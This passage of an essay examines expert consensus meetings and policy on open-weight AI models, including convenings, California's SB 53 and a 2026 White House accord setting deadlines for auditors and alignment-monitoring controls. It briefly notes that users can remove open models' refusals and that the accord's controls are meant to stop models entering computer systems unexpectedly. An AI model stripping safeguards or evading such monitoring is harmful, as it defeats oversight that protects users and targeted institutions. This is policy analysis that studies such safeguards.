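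Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel defend the conferences in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*. They separate agreement among researchers about the science from agreement between researchers and the rest of society about what to do with it. A conference can contribute to the second even when the science is settled. A 1983 Danish conference on breast cancer screening reached a different conclusion from a 1977 NIH conference, advising against general screening even for women over 50. Solomon herself has explained that countries with different resources or values may need different recommendations. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel also object that she examined only two of more than 150 NIH conferences in detail, without showing that they were typical.

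Their defence suits the meetings on open models, which mostly dealt with what developers and governments should do. It also limits what those meetings can establish. Experts can know how quickly hospitals repair their software, but they have no special knowledge of how many extra cyberattacks people should accept for wider access to AI.

### Judging claims one at a time

A document can contain both strong and weak agreements, so readers should weigh each claim separately. The table applies Miller's conditions to four claims from the dispute.

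| Claim | How well it meets the conditions |
|---|---|
| Users can remove an open model's refusals | Well. The meaning is clear, several research groups have shown it, and both supporters and critics of open weights accept it |
| Publishing weights tends to increase both the benefits and the harms of a model | Partly. People with opposed interests accept it, but the evidence was thin in 2024 |
| No major company has released an open model that it clearly should not have | Poorly. The Bellagio signatories gave no standard for "clearly", and methods of measuring harm were immature |
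| Safety belongs to the whole system at least as much as to the model | Partly. Accidents with real products support it, but the Columbia group set aside skilled attackers, who control their own systems |

Some findings hardly need a consensus because anyone can check them. The Columbia group found that most of the content filters it compared work only in English, and it wouldn't matter if every participant had worked for Mozilla. Agreement and the choice of participants both matter most for claims that outsiders can't easily check.

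### Four objections to convenings

The hosts of a convening choose its guests, and the hosts of the Columbia series had taken a side before the first meeting. François and colleagues date the start of the series to October 2023, when Mozilla and Columbia coordinated the open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison". Somebody has to choose the guests, and people with a shared goal can do useful practical work, but nobody should present their agreement as the view of experts in general.

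But inviting more people doesn't always help. Stegenga notes that some of the doctors at the influenza meeting dismissed any evidence that didn't come from randomised trials, so inviting them threatened to narrow the evidence under discussion. He would add participants only as long as they improve the use of evidence, because a very mixed group may never agree. Miller considers diversity necessary in itself, as a check on biases nobody has noticed. Stegenga's limit makes sense for a question about viruses, but at a meeting about releasing a model, it could exclude the hospital managers and bank customers who would bear the risk.

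**Companies gain respectability without giving anything up.** A company can send an employee to a convening, have them listed as an author and carry on as before, as Meta's release of Llama 4 showed. Defenders reply that people speak more candidly when they aren't making commitments, and that critics can later quote the text against the company. Anyone can indeed compare Meta's conduct with the standards its policy director endorsed at Bellagio, but embarrassment is a weak penalty. A convening deserves more credit for changing a company's conduct if the company later made a sacrifice it hadn't already planned.

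**Vague wording hides disagreement.** Miller gives the example of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates agreed on a document whose key terms, such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights", different communities could interpret in their own ways. Vague wording hides disagreement even among scientists. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel describe how the biochemist Peter Mitchell published a table to show growing support for his theory of how cells move ions. The table listed some colleagues as half convinced of the theory when they were fully convinced of only half of it. The basic version of the theory contained so little that some of the theory's strongest opponents endorsed it.

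Vague agreements can still help people work together. The Cairo delegates worked together partly by standardising population data across many countries. Bellagio's call for "precautionary friction" could help in a similar way if it led developers to share test methods. But it would not establish how long Tarn should wait, and it would be a mistake to read it as an agreement on that question.

Beatty and Alfred Moore suggest a way to keep disagreement visible. A group would adopt a position only if its members, including the minority who opposed it, agreed that the discussion had been good enough to let it stand as the group's position. The group could then report that some members still thought the position was wrong. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel think this asks too much, because determined minorities seldom give in. Their objection seems right for open models, since a biosecurity specialist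 who expects a release to help cause a pandemic is unlikely to let it go ahead because the discussion was fair.

**The public is absent.** In Denmark's consensus conferences, which began in the 1980s, randomly selected citizens questioned experts about subjects such as genetic engineering and air pollution. None of the main meetings on open models worked this way. The Danish approach partly answers the usual objection that ordinary people can't judge technical evidence, because the experts supply the evidence and the citizens can concentrate on what to do about it. It is less clear how much difference citizens make. *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public* proposes reviewing the NIH conferences to find out whether their public sessions affected the final recommendations.

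### The missing Chinese laboratories

None of the five meetings in 2023 and 2024 included a Chinese AI company. This was partly excusable at the time, because Meta was the best-known publisher of open models. By 2026 the strongest open models came from Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the people who decide whether to publish those models had taken part in none of these agreements.

Their absence weakens the agreements as evidence. Chinese developers know things that the participants could only guess, such as how much private testing their companies do, why they publish their weights, and whether they would keep doing so if a rival stopped. A group of Americans and Europeans may also share an assumption that none of them notices. At Bellagio, for instance, the participants discussed how companies and governments should share responsibility within a country. A Chinese participant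 might have asked what happens when the state can stop a company from publishing abroad, which Beijing's draft export rules could now allow.

It weakens the agreements in practice too. If American and European developers all promised to delay their most capable open models, a Chinese release could cut the delay short. The developers who had kept their promise would probably be slower to make another.

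Organisers could reply that Chinese employees may not be free to speak, and that American companies would take a political risk by meeting them while two House committees are urging restrictions on Chinese models. Both difficulties are real, but the Bellagio rule that participants speak only for themselves, which weakens any agreement they reach, would also make it easier for a Chinese engineer to attend.

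They could also point out that Chinese companies have taken similar precautions without attending. Z.ai gave security partners time to test GLM-5.3 before publishing it, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If developers who never met the Bellagio group reached the same conclusion from their own evidence, that would support the group's advice more than another dozen signatures from Washington. Miller's test is whether something else explains the agreement better, and China's proposed export ban might explain Moonshot's caution. Z.ai's decision came earlier and is harder to explain by the ban, although the company may have wanted good publicity.

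The absence of Chinese laboratories affects some conclusions more than others. A Chinese laboratory can use a good test of tamper resistance that it didn't help design, but it has much less reason to accept a threshold that its American competitors chose.

### Should a research conference do it instead?

Rishi Bommasani's *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) separates three tasks: producing evidence, gathering it together, and establishing what experts agree it shows. Researchers already produce a great deal of evidence, and the International Scientific Report on AI, written by 96 experts with the backing of 30 countries, gathers it together. He finds no established institution for the third task and proposes that NeurIPS, the largest and best-known AI research conference, lead it.

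He considers government AI summits unsuitable because politics dominates them. In 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke at the British summit about addressing the full range of AI risks. In 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Bommasani takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors from them, considering expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors meet repeatedly and reach agreement through discussion, without voting. If they can't agree, they use standard terms for likelihood, describe the competing interpretations and attach the dissenting comments. Outsiders then review the drafts several times.

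This process would prevent several of the faults described above, particularly hidden disagreement. NeurIPS would also be more open than an invitation-only meeting. Researchers from Chinese laboratories could take part without waiting for Carnegie or Mozilla to invite them, and Bommasani suggests using the conference's online review system to help people who can't get visas.

One weakness of the proposal that matters for open models is that AI companies supply much of the conference's money, part of its leadership and many of its attendees. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks that conflict-of-interest rules can manage it, as they do when NeurIPS reviews papers. Reviewing papers is easier, though, because an organiser can find reviewers with no connection to a particular paper. A large share of the field has an employer or funder with a stake in whether companies are free to publish their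 weights.

The other weakness is speed. The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, while Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 two months apart. A process that slow would repeatedly have Solomon's problem of arriving too late. NeurIPS could still work on questions that outlast particular models, such as how to measure tamper resistance or which baseline to use for marginal risk. Someone faster would have to make decisions about individual releases.

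Solomon cautions in *Scientific consensus needs dissent* that agreement among experts, even when reached through a perfect process, makes a conclusion more likely to be right but not certain. The public also has to be able to trust that the experts are trying to find the truth.

### From an expert group to a California law

California provides the clearest case of a group of experts' work leading to a law on advanced AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he announced that three people would help the state develop better rules. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed the vetoed bill, and Cuéllar had signed the Bellagio paper. The group published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments, and issued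 the final version that June. Bommasani was one of the lead writers. The report took no position on any particular bill.

State Senator Scott Wiener added transparency rules to SB 53 the next month, citing the report, and Newsom signed the bill in September. The table compares the group's main recommendations with SB 53 and with the bill Newsom had vetoed before the group existed.

| Recommendation | In SB 53 (2025)? | Already in SB 1047 (2024)? |
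|---|---|---|
| Make developers publish more about safety | Yes | Yes |
| Set up a system for reporting incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Have outsiders assess the risks | Only in part: large developers must disclose how far they used outsiders | Yes, through yearly audits |
| Give legal protection to outside researchers who test models | No | No |
| Avoid relying on computing power alone to decide whom the rules cover | In part: revenue also counts | In part: cost also counted |

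The group did not invent the parts that became law. Wiener had already put versions of all of them in SB 1047, and his protections for whistleblowers were in SB 53 before the group published its draft. The group's support also did not guarantee that a proposal would pass. Legislators left out the protection for outside researchers and stopped short of requiring independent assessment.

The group probably helped revive an idea the governor had rejected, in a form he would sign. Wiener could present the new rules as the advice of Newsom's own experts, one of whom had opposed the earlier bill. But nobody can tell how much this mattered. SB 53 also had much lower penalties and no rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so Newsom might have signed it without the report.

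The group had an advantage over Bellagio because Governor Newsom had asked for its advice and needed something to replace the bill he had vetoed. Such a request gives experts influence, but it also lets the politician choose them. A supporter of SB 1047 could reasonably say that Newsom picked a group likely to recommend lighter regulation.

### What changed in Paris

François and colleagues write that the results of the second Columbia Convening "informed relevant parts" of the French government's AI Action Summit in February 2025. They don't say which parts. A French official attended the convening, so the government very likely knew about the results, but that doesn't show that the results changed any decision.

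The summit's final declaration, its main public document, is little help in judging the convening's influence. It calls for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent and safe, but doesn't mention the convening or set out the convening's five research directions. France had its own reasons to favour openness, including the success of the French open-model developer Mistral, so the word "open" could easily have appeared without the convening. China's government signed the declaration, while the United States and Britain refused.

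The most concrete result was ROOST, the project for open safety software launched at the summit. It is a real achievement, and companies can use its tools whatever governments decide. But ROOST grew out of the hosts' own work, so it shows that they acted on their findings but not that they persuaded a government. Showing that would take a record such as an earlier draft of the declaration, a budget, or an official's account of what changed after the San Francisco meeting. Without one, the claim that the convening influenced the summit depends on the word of the people who ran it.

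### The White House accord and its dates

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Unlike convenings, the signatories control the models and can do what they promise. But the accord is voluntary, and its first version gave outsiders few ways to tell whether a company was keeping it.

American companies had made similar promises before. In July 2023 seven of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that some of these called for outside oversight, but that the companies didn't say who would audit the technology or hold them to account. More than three years later, the same four companies promised to hire auditors.

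On 3 December 2026 Trump's AI task force met the six companies and set some dates, CNA reported from a White House statement.

| Milestone | Date | What the announced terms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether anyone else will read the findings |
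| Announce a process for controls that monitor the models' alignment | 31 December 2026 | How strict the controls will be |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is |
| Have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

The dates make the accord easier to check. From 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it accepted. Nobody can check "precautionary friction" in this way. However, the companies "committed" to having the minimum standards but only "will aim to" have their board committees meet on time. A company could also meet every deadline with a lenient auditor and low standards, because the dates apply to setting up the checks, not to their results.

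They add even less on open weights. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", but a company can monitor this only while it runs the model itself. None of the four milestones requires an auditor to approve a release, so Tarn could have signed the accord, met all four, and still published its flaw-finding model the next day.

The December statement also contains an agreement about a fact. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They may well be right. But the companies had made the discoveries and the government had reason to prevent a panic, so both would have wanted to reassure people even if the threat were real. Agreement from independent cryptographers would be better evidence.

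The White House named only its own officials and the six companies as participants in the meeting. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. Hugging Face, which distributes many of the world's open models, did not sign it either, and neither did the hospitals and banks that attackers may target. No Chinese laboratory signed it, so its deadlines will not apply to the next model that Z.ai or Moonshot publishes.
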